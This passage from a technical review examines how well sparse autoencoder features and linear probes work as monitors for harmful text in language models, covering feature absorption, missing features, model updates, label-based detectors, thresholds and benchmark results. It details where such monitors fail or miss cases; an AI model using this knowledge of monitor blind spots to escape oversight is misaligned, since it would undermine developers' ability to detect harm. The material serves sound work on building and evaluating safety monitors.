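The high scores are consistent with the poor results for brain sciences and transit, because Tian and colleagues test whether a feature fires on more texts like the ones it already fires on, which are the texts a perfectly precise label would describe. A feature that is labelled "scam emails" but responds mainly to scams about parcels could score 1.0 on this test and still miss nearly every other kind of scam. The test also counts any value above zero as a success, so an alarm with a higher threshold would miss more. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on a monitor's sensitivity than to an estimate of it.

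Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues corrected for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven autoencoder designs they compared. At a given size, dictionaries that let more features fire per token had somewhat higher sensitivity. Developers choosing a dictionary size must trade sensitivity against coverage, because a small dictionary is less likely to have a feature for a rare harm.

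### How a narrow feature can silence a general one

Part of the explanation lies in the penalty on firing in the autoencoder's loss. Suppose a model represents "scam" as the direction (1, 0) and "fake invoice" as the direction (0, 1), and that every fake invoice is a scam. An ordinary scam gives the activation (1, 0), and a fake invoice gives (1, 1). The autoencoder has two features, which should ideally take these values:

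$$f_{\text{scam}} = \max(0, x_1), \qquad f_{\text{invoice}} = \max(0, x_2)$$

with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). There is another solution. The scam feature can use the weights (1, −1), and the invoice feature can have the decoder direction (1, 1), which contains the scam direction as well:

$$f_{\text{scam}} = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad f_{\text{invoice}} = \max(0, x_2)$$

Both solutions reconstruct both activations exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. To compute the penalty, multiply each feature's value by the length of its decoder direction, add up the results, and multiply the sum by λ.

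| Email | Solution | "Scam" value | "Invoice" value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam | Ideal | 1 | 0 | λ |
| Ordinary scam | Alternative | 1 | 0 | λ |
| Fake invoice | Ideal | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| Fake invoice | Alternative | 0 | 1 | 1.41λ |

The alternative has the lower loss, so training pushes the autoencoder towards it. The scam feature now fires only on scams, so its label is accurate whenever it fires, but it never fires on fake invoices. If a fifth of all scams are fake invoices, its sensitivity is 80%. The model's activation and the rebuilt one both still contain the scam direction, so a probe trained on either could detect it. A developer relying on labels would have to think of adding the invoice feature to the alarm, and that feature's label may mention invoices but not fraud.

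Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, identified this fault and named it feature absorption, because the narrow feature absorbs the direction of the general one. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting much like the scam example, and found that a small autoencoder learned it from artificial data.

To look for absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues studied the first letters of words, because they could check every case. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead. It points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When they set this feature to zero, the model favored the correct first letter much less.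 When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter from that part of the "short" feature.

Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer features firing per token. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it registers a case only if the main features don't fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates. It misses cases where several narrow features fire in place of the main ones, or where the main feature still fires weakly. No feature recognized first letters as well as a linear probe did.

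Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". Templeton and colleagues, studying Claude 3 Sonnet, found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A developer can handle splitting by setting an alarm on the whole group, if they can tell from the labels which features belong to it. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains, with a label that seems to cover everything.

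### Designs that reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features so that its first 2,048 had to rebuild the activation on their own, then its first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

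$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the activation as rebuilt from the first $m$ features only.

In the scam example, suppose the smallest group contains the scam feature but not the invoice feature. If the scam feature stays at zero on a fake invoice, the smallest group has a squared error of 2. If it fires with a value of 1, the error falls to 1. The invoice feature can't reduce this error because it isn't in the group, so training pushes the scam feature to fire on every scam.

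Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter test on Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features firing per token on average. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for a standard one. The Matryoshka dictionary also needed one feature per letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the standard dictionary, and took about 50% longer to train. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, found that absorption increased with dictionary size in every design it compared, but only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries.

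This is a large improvement with a modest drawback, but it comes with another fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an autoencoder with too few features mixes related concepts together, because a blend of two concepts gives a smaller error than one concept alone. The inner groups of a Matryoshka dictionary are small autoencoders of this kind, so its scam feature may also respond slightly to things that often accompany scams, such as talk of payments. Honest emails about payments could then raise its value. Weighting the group sizes differently in the loss improves the balance between the two faults but removes neither. The paper also reports such mixing in every ordinary dictionary tested, with sizes between 128 and 65,536 features.

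A feature with less absorption can still miss cases. Tian and colleagues point out that Matryoshka features also became less sensitive as dictionaries grew. Absorption is therefore probably not the only cause of missed cases.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. It assigns narrow features to general ones and lets a narrow feature fire only if its general feature is firing. In the scam example, the invoice feature could not fire while the scam feature was at zero, which rules out the alternative solution. The design matched or beat the best existing ones on absorption at many sizes, and it held up about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries as its size increased.

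However, their own analysis shows that two features firing together can mean little. In one of their dictionaries, a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when a feature for times and dates was also firing, even though the times-and-dates feature had very low values and was unrelated to politics. Similarly, a general scam feature could satisfy the rule with a value far below the alarm threshold, so a developer would still have to check how strongly it fires on each kind of scam.

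Most of these comparisons use spelling. First letters are convenient because it is clear which words start with S, but a rate of 0.05 for letters may not hold for fraud or weapons. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which is closer to what monitoring requires. A developer could do the same for a particular harm by listing its subtypes, collecting examples of each, and checking whether the general feature fails to activate on any of them.

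### Harms without a feature of their own

Sometimes a dictionary has no general feature for a concept. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries lacked features for many rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues searched them for features representing several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to estimate how common a concept must be to have its own feature. In the largest dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having one if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

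A developer might respond by training the autoencoder on extra text about the harm. This may work if the concept has to appear often in the autoencoder's training text, but not if it has to appear often in the language model's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which one matters, because they trained the autoencoders on nearly the same mix of text as the model.

The number of missing features may be very large. Olah (2024) observes in *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?* that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries have features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each of these has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionaries found. Olah suspects that features rarer than some threshold may be practically impossible to extract without a much more efficient method.

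Other concepts are common but spread over many features. Turner, Jermyn and Batson found a feature that fired close to the word "brain" in their neuroscience snippets, often where the main feature did not fire. Among the 50 features that fired on the most snippets, different groups fired on different kinds of snippet. The feature that fired on the most snippets was sometimes a poor choice for an alarm. For neuroscience, it fired on descriptions of experiments with human subjects, whether or not they were about the brain, and for transit, the team could not work out what it responded to. Tourist attractions were the exception, because one feature for their history fired on every highly relevant snippet.

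This suggests setting alarms on groups of features, which should catch more cases but would also combine every member's false alarms. But Turner, Jermyn and Batson could not find a combination of features they understood that accounted for all the clear instances of a concept.

The remaining possibility is that the harm lies in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, $x - \hat{x}$, in dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. If it were random noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. They fitted a matrix $B$ to make $Bx$ as close as possible to the error:

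$$Bx \approx x - \hat{x}$$

Depending on the dictionary, this simple formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. The paper interprets these results to mean that the activations contain groups of directions that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn. If a harmful pattern lies along one of these directions, a probe could still detect it even though no feature does.

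A larger dictionary helps only somewhat. The tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs badly are mostly ones that a large dictionary also reconstructs badly. The total error shrinks as dictionaries grow, but in the middle layers, with the number of features firing per token held fixed, the part of the error that the matrix could not predict stayed about the same size. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on that part alone, the features were harder to interpret than those from the predictable part. Leaving out the unpredictable part also made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to how large that part was.

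### When the model changes

A developer finds good features and checks their sensitivity on one version of a model. Companies keep training their models, first to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and later to fix faults or add abilities. The developer then has to apply an autoencoder trained on the old version's activations to those of the new version.

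Autoencoders trained on a base model can work fairly well on its chat version by average measures, yet lose information that a safety monitor would look for. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took public autoencoders that Google had trained on a base Gemma model and trained a copy of them further on chat conversations. The chat model predicted text about equally well whether its activations were replaced with reconstructions from the original or the updated autoencoders. The paper also tested how well each set rebuilt the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which matters more for safety. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity to the true one of 0.98 with the updated autoencoders but only 0.86 with the originals, where 1 means that two directions are identical. At 0.86, about a quarter of the direction's squared length lies outside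 what the autoencoder rebuilds, compared with about 4% at 0.98.

The layer a feature comes from can matter too. *DLM-Scope* (2026) ran a similar comparison on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. At five of the six layers tested, autoencoders trained on the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-trained version as autoencoders trained for that version. At the deepest layer, they did noticeably worse. A developer who expects to keep training a model may therefore do better with features from earlier layers, if the harm shows up there.

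Developers also change models without training them, for instance by pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's public autoencoders to pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B. Removing half the weights with a method called Wanda, which considers both a weight's size and the inputs it receives, raised the share of variance the autoencoders left unexplained only from 1.1% to 2.4%. Removing the smallest half instead raised it to 7.7% and cut the average number of features firing on a token from 11.4 to 4.5. An alarm that depended on one of the lost features would stop working without an error message, and the developer might mistake the silence for good behaviour.

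For monitoring, the evidence is not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that people who prune moderately with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries. The experiments measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations or preserves the model's predictions, and a harmful pattern accounts for a tiny part of either measure. Weng and colleagues' most accurate dictionary, for example, had no usable safety features. A developer would need to know whether the scam feature still fires on the same scams as before, and whether its label still fits.

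A developer can check the monitor directly by running the same set of harmful and harmless examples through it after every change to the model. This requires some marked examples, which labelled features were supposed to make unnecessary, but far fewer than training a probe might take. If the check fails, the developer can train a new autoencoder, but it will not simply restore the old features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that even with Matryoshka training, separate runs do not reliably produce the same useful features. The developer would have to label the new features, search for ones that respond to the harm and set the thresholds again.

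## Finding harmful text with features chosen by their labels alone

In the simplest label-based monitor, a developer searches the feature labels for a harm such as fraud and sets an alarm on the matching features. Researchers call a feature used this way a zero-shot detector, because nobody used marked examples of the harm to choose or train it. If these detectors work well, a developer can add a new harm to the monitor with just a new search.

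Shone and Dunlap tested this approach in November 2026 on the neurons of open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages on which each fires most strongly, its automated description, and a readout of what it contributes to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for texts close in meaning to a query, but usually worse than classifiers trained on marked examples.

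The win over keyword search matters because a neuron that responded only to the word "scam" would do no better than a search for that word. However, the selection drew on example passages and output readouts as well as labels, so the result doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

A developer without marked examples can also ask the monitored model whether a text is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found this a reasonable baseline when computation during use is not limited, although probes could do substantially better with enough training data. The main argument for using labelled features instead is therefore that computing a feature's value takes almost no extra computation, while asking the model takes more for every response.

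### Searching the labels

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the kind of database needed for such a search. It describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and users can query it in plain language. A small model that the researchers trained for this task wrote the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's by automated measures. But the description that omits "John" for the neuron that adds that name also came from this database.

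The obvious search term can also lead to the wrong feature. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels, lists one for Google's Gemma 2 27B with the short label "harm", which a developer searching for that word would find immediately. According to a longer label written by a different model, the feature fires on the word "harm" and close variants such as "harmful". If the longer label is right, the feature would fire on a safety notice containing such words but could stay at zero throughout bomb-making instructions that never used them.

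More specific searches help, but the developer then has to guess the labelling model's wording. The features that matter for fraud might have labels such as "urgent requests for payment" or "messages impersonating a bank". A similarity search can find these without an exact match. An agent can also read the passages each label was based on and discard features that respond to the wrong thing.

This step can reintroduce marked data, even if nobody calls it that. If the agent writes ten scam emails and ten honest ones to check whether a feature tells them apart, it has made a small marked dataset, and the developer could have used the same twenty emails to train a simple probe. Templeton and colleagues do this on an even smaller scale when they try a prompt about the concept and then some contrasting prompts. This takes little effort, but a fair comparison with probes would give both methods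 the same examples.

### Combining several features

A single feature is likely to miss some forms of a harm, so the developer may want to monitor a group of features. The simplest rule raises an alarm if any feature in the group exceeds its threshold. If each of 20 features raises a false alarm on a different 0.1% of harmless conversations, the group has a false-alarm rate of 2%. In 100,000 conversations, nearly all harmless, the group would raise about 2,000 false alarms, compared with about 100 for a single feature.

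Adding up the features' values avoids some of this, because an alarm can then require several features to fire together. But one feature may peak at 5 and another at 50, and the second would dominate the sum. The developer can correct for this without marked data by dividing each feature's value by its highest value on ordinary text. The developer does need marked examples to give more weight to the features that best separate harmful from harmless text, or to test groups of 5, 20 and 50 features and keep whichever scores best.

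### Going from tokens to a whole response

The rule for combining tokens can matter as much as the choice of features. Cunningham and colleagues compared two rules for linear probes that they had trained in the same way to detect requests for help with biological weapons. One rule averages over all tokens, which works poorly on long inputs because a short dangerous passage gets lost among harmless text. The other scores each token and keeps a moving average of the scores:

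$$m_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, m_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $m_t$ starts at zero. The score for the whole text is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. The probe that averaged over the whole text did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which takes about 0.6% as much computation as the main model. With the moving average, the probe's performance was between that of the classifiers that take 2% and 9% as much computation as the main model.

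The same rules apply to a feature's values. The table compares three invented responses of 1,000 tokens each.

| Response | Average value | Highest value | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam: 5 on ten tokens in a row, 0 elsewhere | 0.05 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Harmless: 5 on one token, 0 elsewhere | 0.005 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless: 0.1 on every token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the moving average ranks the scam above both harmless responses. The plain average ranks it below the third response, and the highest value does not separate it from the second.

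Taking the highest value also makes false alarms more likely in longer responses. If a feature has one strong false firing per 100,000 tokens, about 1% of 1,000-token responses will contain one, as will almost 10% of 10,000-token responses. A developer who monitors both long coding sessions and short chats would need a different threshold for each.

Cunningham and colleagues set the weight in the moving average to 0.5 because it worked best in preliminary experiments. A developer with no marked data could use the same weight, but could not check whether it suits a feature that fires on one word in each sentence of a scam rather than on ten words in a row.

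### Setting the threshold

A probe trained by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions, has a natural threshold at a score of zero, where it estimates a 50% chance that the text is harmful. Zero has no such meaning for a feature, because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and that training determines when the feature starts to fire.

Neurons lack a natural threshold too. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. An alarm needs a far higher threshold, because a neuron exceeds its 97th percentile about 30 times in a typical 1,000-token response, and an alarm set there would go off on nearly every response.

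The developer can set the threshold from ordinary traffic without marking any conversations as harmful. For example, the developer can run the feature on 100,000 past conversations and choose the value that only 100 of them exceed. This fixes the number of alarms that staff will have to review, as long as future traffic looks like past traffic. The developer still needs examples of the harm to find out how many harmful conversations fall below the threshold.

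Even a trained probe's natural threshold can fail on unfamiliar text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for four models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

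The probes' scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, while the word-based classifier scored 0.64. At their natural threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

A feature labelled "making explosives" may activate on a harmless question about bath bombs. Harmless prompts that sound harmful are a good test for such false alarms, and they are easier to collect than real attacks. Developers can use them to measure a realistic false-alarm rate, but not sensitivity, which is the share of harmful text the feature detects.

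### A training-free guard that uses marked data

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, built a monitor from a small group of features, typically 32. The monitor scores each token as the model generates it and stops the response once a score passes a preset threshold. They compared it with guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Some guard models classify only finished text, while others classify each token as it appears. Training the second kind usually requires a dataset in which people have marked the individual harmful tokens.

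Fang and colleagues call their method training-free, and it does avoid marking tokens. But they choose the features from marked conversations and do not use labels. They take conversations that public datasets have already marked as safe or unsafe, record each feature's highest value in each conversation, and compute

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

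where $\mu$ is the mean of feature $j$'s highest values in the safe or unsafe conversations and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose one feature averages 3 on unsafe conversations and 0.5 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. Its score is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1. Another averages 6 and 1, with standard deviations of 8 and 2. The gap between its averages is twice as large, but its score is only 0.5 because its values are so erratic.

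The highest-scoring features form the monitor, and the risk score of token $t$ is a weighted sum of their values:

$$c_t = \sum_j s_j\, f_j(x_t)$$

The weights of this linear score come from marked examples, so it is a simple probe on 32 features. Fang and colleagues also tried a more complex classifier that used 10,000 features, and it did about equally well.

The results are F1 scores multiplied by 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the monitor flags), so it is high only when both are high. On prompts, NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 across three benchmarks, compared with 88.6 for the best guard model that reads finished text and 84.4 for the best that reads token by token. On responses, NExT-Guard averaged 84.3, compared with 78.0 and 77.0, respectively. The results on individual response benchmarks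 are less clear. The table shows the best guard model of each kind on each benchmark.

| Response benchmark | NExT-Guard | Best guard reading token by token | Best guard reading finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 86.3 |

NExT-Guard's lead on responses comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two benchmarks, it averages about 82, while the strongest token-by-token guard averages about 84. This is probably because benchmarks differ in what they count as unsafe. No developer's guard model scored above 64 on SafeRLHF. Fang and colleagues took their marked conversations from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If these included SafeRLHF, their feature selection could adapt to that benchmark's definition of unsafe, while the guard models applied their own.

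F1 is also a poor guide to how a monitor would perform on real traffic. If half the texts in a benchmark are unsafe, a monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 67. The same monitor would be useless on traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, because 999 of every 1,000 flags would be false alarms.

The results are more encouraging about what dictionaries contain, since an ordinary model's dictionary evidently has features that work. Fang and colleagues built their main system on a guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, but also tried Qwen3-8B, which was not trained as a guard. With autoencoders at a middle or late layer, the Qwen3-8B version scored between 80 and 85 on the three response benchmarks. Moving from layer 9 to layer 18 raised F1 by roughly 20 points on average, so even a good search for features would give a poor monitor at the wrong layer. It remains unclear whether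 a developer could have found the working features by reading their labels, because the comparison has no version with features chosen that way.

To check the timing, people marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses where it was easy to locate. NExT-Guard's alarms tended to come close to that point. Two token-by-token guards often raised theirs before anything unsafe had appeared, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reliance on single keywords.

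### Better labels, tested by steering

When a zero-shot detector fails, the label may be at fault rather than the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar argument about AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its steering test measures how well different methods can make a model write about a given concept while still following instructions in fluent English. Wu and colleagues concluded that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at this, and that a plain prompt worked much better than changing the model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the features tested did not show how well autoencoders can work, partly because of how researchers had selected and labelled them.

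Their alternative takes labels from people. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven of its forums and measured the share of tokens in each post on which a feature fires. They treated the feature as predicting a tag when that share passed a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best match. The match score is a version of F1 that adjusts for how rare the tag is:

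$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + r\,FP + FN}, \qquad r = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts with the tag that the feature flags, $FN$ is the number of posts with the tag that it misses, and $FP$ is the number of posts without the tag that it flags. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, set at one in a thousand.

Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball", and a feature catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 20 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.80. The adjustment counts each false alarm about 10 times, because the tag is ten times as common in this collection as in the reference case, and the score falls to 0.42. A developer choosing features for a monitor could use the same formula, with $\pi_0$ set to the harm's rate in real traffic.

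Steering with features chosen and labelled this way came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but did not match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels and also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all, so a comparison with the original scores reflects both changes.

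These gains concern steering. Jørgensen and Hansen use detection to match features with tags, but they judge the labels by what the model writes when they force the features to high values. They also discard features that seem unlikely to steer well, and some of those might have been good detectors.

Success at steering also may not carry over to monitoring because the two use different weights. Steering adds a feature's decoder direction to the activation, whereas a monitor reads the value computed with the encoder's weights. Jørgensen and Hansen note that encoder weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap's neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

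The improved labels also depend on marked data, because a tagged post is a marked example. Stack Exchange users tag posts about baseball and physics for free, but fraudulent messages rarely come with tags from their senders. A developer who wanted labels of this quality for harms would have to pay people or use a language model to mark the texts.

### Flagging unusual text without naming the harm

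Searching labels finds only harms that the developer has thought of. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that instead learns what safe text looks like and flags whatever differs from it. The detector therefore needs neither a label for the harm nor examples of it.

This kind of anomaly detection usually works badly on data with thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues address this by using a property they call local sparsity. Similar texts tend to activate largely the same few features, so the detector can compare a text with its neighbours on a small part of the dictionary. They also prove that, when this property holds, the number of safe examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features that neighbouring texts share, and only logarithmically with the dictionary's size.

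The simpler of their two methods runs a collection of safe texts through the model and its autoencoder and sorts them into clusters with similar feature values. It then keeps the features that fire most often across the whole collection. For a new text, the method finds the nearest cluster and adds up how far the text's values differ from that cluster's averages:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \lvert f_j(x) - \mu_j \rvert$$

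$M$ is the set of features it has kept, and $\mu_j$ is the cluster's average value for feature $j$. Suppose a cluster of cooking questions averages 4 on a feature for food and 2 on a feature for step-by-step instructions. An ordinary cooking question with values of 5 and 2 scores 1. A text with values of 0 and 6 scores 8, which may be high enough to trigger an alarm.

Because the method keeps the features most common in safe text, it probably discards any feature for nerve agents or phishing, which a search of labels would aim to find. The method instead detects harm through unusual values of ordinary features.

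Chen and colleagues tested six models. The simpler method's AUROC ranged from 0.76 on the smallest, Qwen 1.5B, to 0.94 on Llama 3 8B. The AUROC of a second method, which adapts the autoencoder to each cluster, ranged from 0.79 to 0.92. A linear probe trained on marked examples scored at least 0.97 on every model.

On four of the six models, the best unsupervised detector was one of the two methods, though its advantage over older techniques was sometimes tiny. On Qwen3 8B, the better of the two scored 0.917, while Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from the bulk of the data, scored 0.914. The gap was much wider on GPT-oss 20B, at 0.919 against 0.843.

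A monitor can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still perform poorly at the very low false-alarm rates needed in deployment. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for judging deployed monitors and use a version that focuses on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Marked data helps here too. The method already assumes that the developer has a collection of text they know to be safe. Chen and colleagues noticed that unsafe texts tend to fall into a few of the safe clusters, so they used a small marked set, at most 1% of the data, to adjust the scores in each cluster. They report near-optimal performance with this adjustment.

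The detector measures how unusual a text is, which is only loosely related to harm. It may give a high score to a harmless question in a rare dialect and a low score to a fraudulent invoice that resembles honest ones. The score also comes without an explanation, though a developer could look up the labels of the features that contributed most to it. A wrong label would then mislead the person reviewing the alarm, but would not stop the detector from raising it.

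## Classifiers trained on features compared with classifiers trained on raw activations

A developer who has marked examples of a harm can train a classifier on them and doesn't need feature labels to choose features. The classifier's input can be the raw activations or, as in Fang and colleagues' monitor, the feature values that a sparse autoencoder computes from them. The argument for using features is that a classifier built on a few readable ones might work better under distribution shift, when the examples a monitor processes in use differ from those used to build it.

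### Why a few readable features might work better

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a classifier can learn. Noise appears only in the training examples, not in new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout that source but not elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. More data from the same source reduces the noise but leaves the spurious correlations in place. For example, if every scam email in a collection dates from 2024 and no legitimate email does, a classifier can label them all correctly using only the date.

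A linear probe on raw activations has thousands of weights, so it can combine many faint accidental patterns more easily than a classifier limited to a handful of features. Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each represented by one feature or a small cluster of features. If so, a classifier restricted to a few features would rely on those concepts' features rather than on accidental patterns.

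Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the main counter-argument in *Position*. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains strictly less information about a token than the original activation, so a classifier that uses the reconstruction has less information available. The same limit applies to the feature values, because the encoder computes all of them from the activation.

Features can still be easier for a classifier to use than raw activations, even if they carry less information. Suppose each activation has two numbers: (1, 0) for phishing, (−1, 0) for malware, (0, 1) for cooking and (0, −1) for sport. To detect the two harms, a linear probe must give a score $w \cdot x + b$ above zero for both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Those two scores add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The probe must also give scores below zero for both harmless topics, which likewise add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be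 negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions. If an autoencoder has one feature per topic, a classifier can detect the harms by adding the phishing and malware features.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. With a million concepts, 100 of them present at once, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical activation has around 4,000 dimensions. Features could therefore help in principle, especially when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

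In their experiments, sparse autoencoders failed on such combinations. A slower method that solves a separate optimization problem for each activation recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true concept directions, but not when given the autoencoders' dictionaries, because the learned directions were substantially wrong. The potential advantage is real, but it depends on better dictionaries than those tested.

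### Prompts unlike the training examples

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early comparison, reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on features and on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. The classifiers took their inputs from the middle layer of a small 18-layer model and then of Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the team used a dictionary of a million features. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included other synthetic prompts and one set written by people.

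On the synthetic test sets, the feature classifiers did about as well as the raw-activation classifiers or slightly better. On the human-written prompts, the raw-activation classifiers did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature classifiers had their largest advantage on a synthetic set translated into several languages and encoding schemes, where they scored an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifiers scored 0.90. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before translation.

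Bricken and colleagues present these results as preliminary and call raw activations a strong baseline. The translated set does test distribution shift, but the human-written set is closer to the text a monitor would process. The feature classifiers also needed more preparation. The team trained the autoencoders on extra biology text, which improved scores on every test set except the human-written one.

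The team also tested whether the autoencoder had lost useful information. Where features did worse than raw activations, they removed the difference by adding the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. A classifier trained on that leftover part alone did about as well as one trained on features or on raw activations. The team did not investigate why, but suggests that the penalty on firing makes feature values too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the leftover part.

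In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 to test performance under distribution shift. The last group came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from the training set, as well as harmless requests with alarming text.

A linear probe on raw activations scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single feature could separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

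The team then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations to see how much information it had discarded. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes trained on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original autoencoder, the loss was about 27 times larger on the shifted prompts than on familiar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the autoencoder kept all the important information.

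Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the dictionary may have learned those concepts badly or missed some. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the true signal, in which case limiting a classifier to a few features would not steer it toward the right ones.

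The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this result and similar ones from other groups. They still expected autoencoders to help investigate puzzling behaviour in models, and Google DeepMind went on to release the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders in December 2025.

### Few, unbalanced or mislabelled examples

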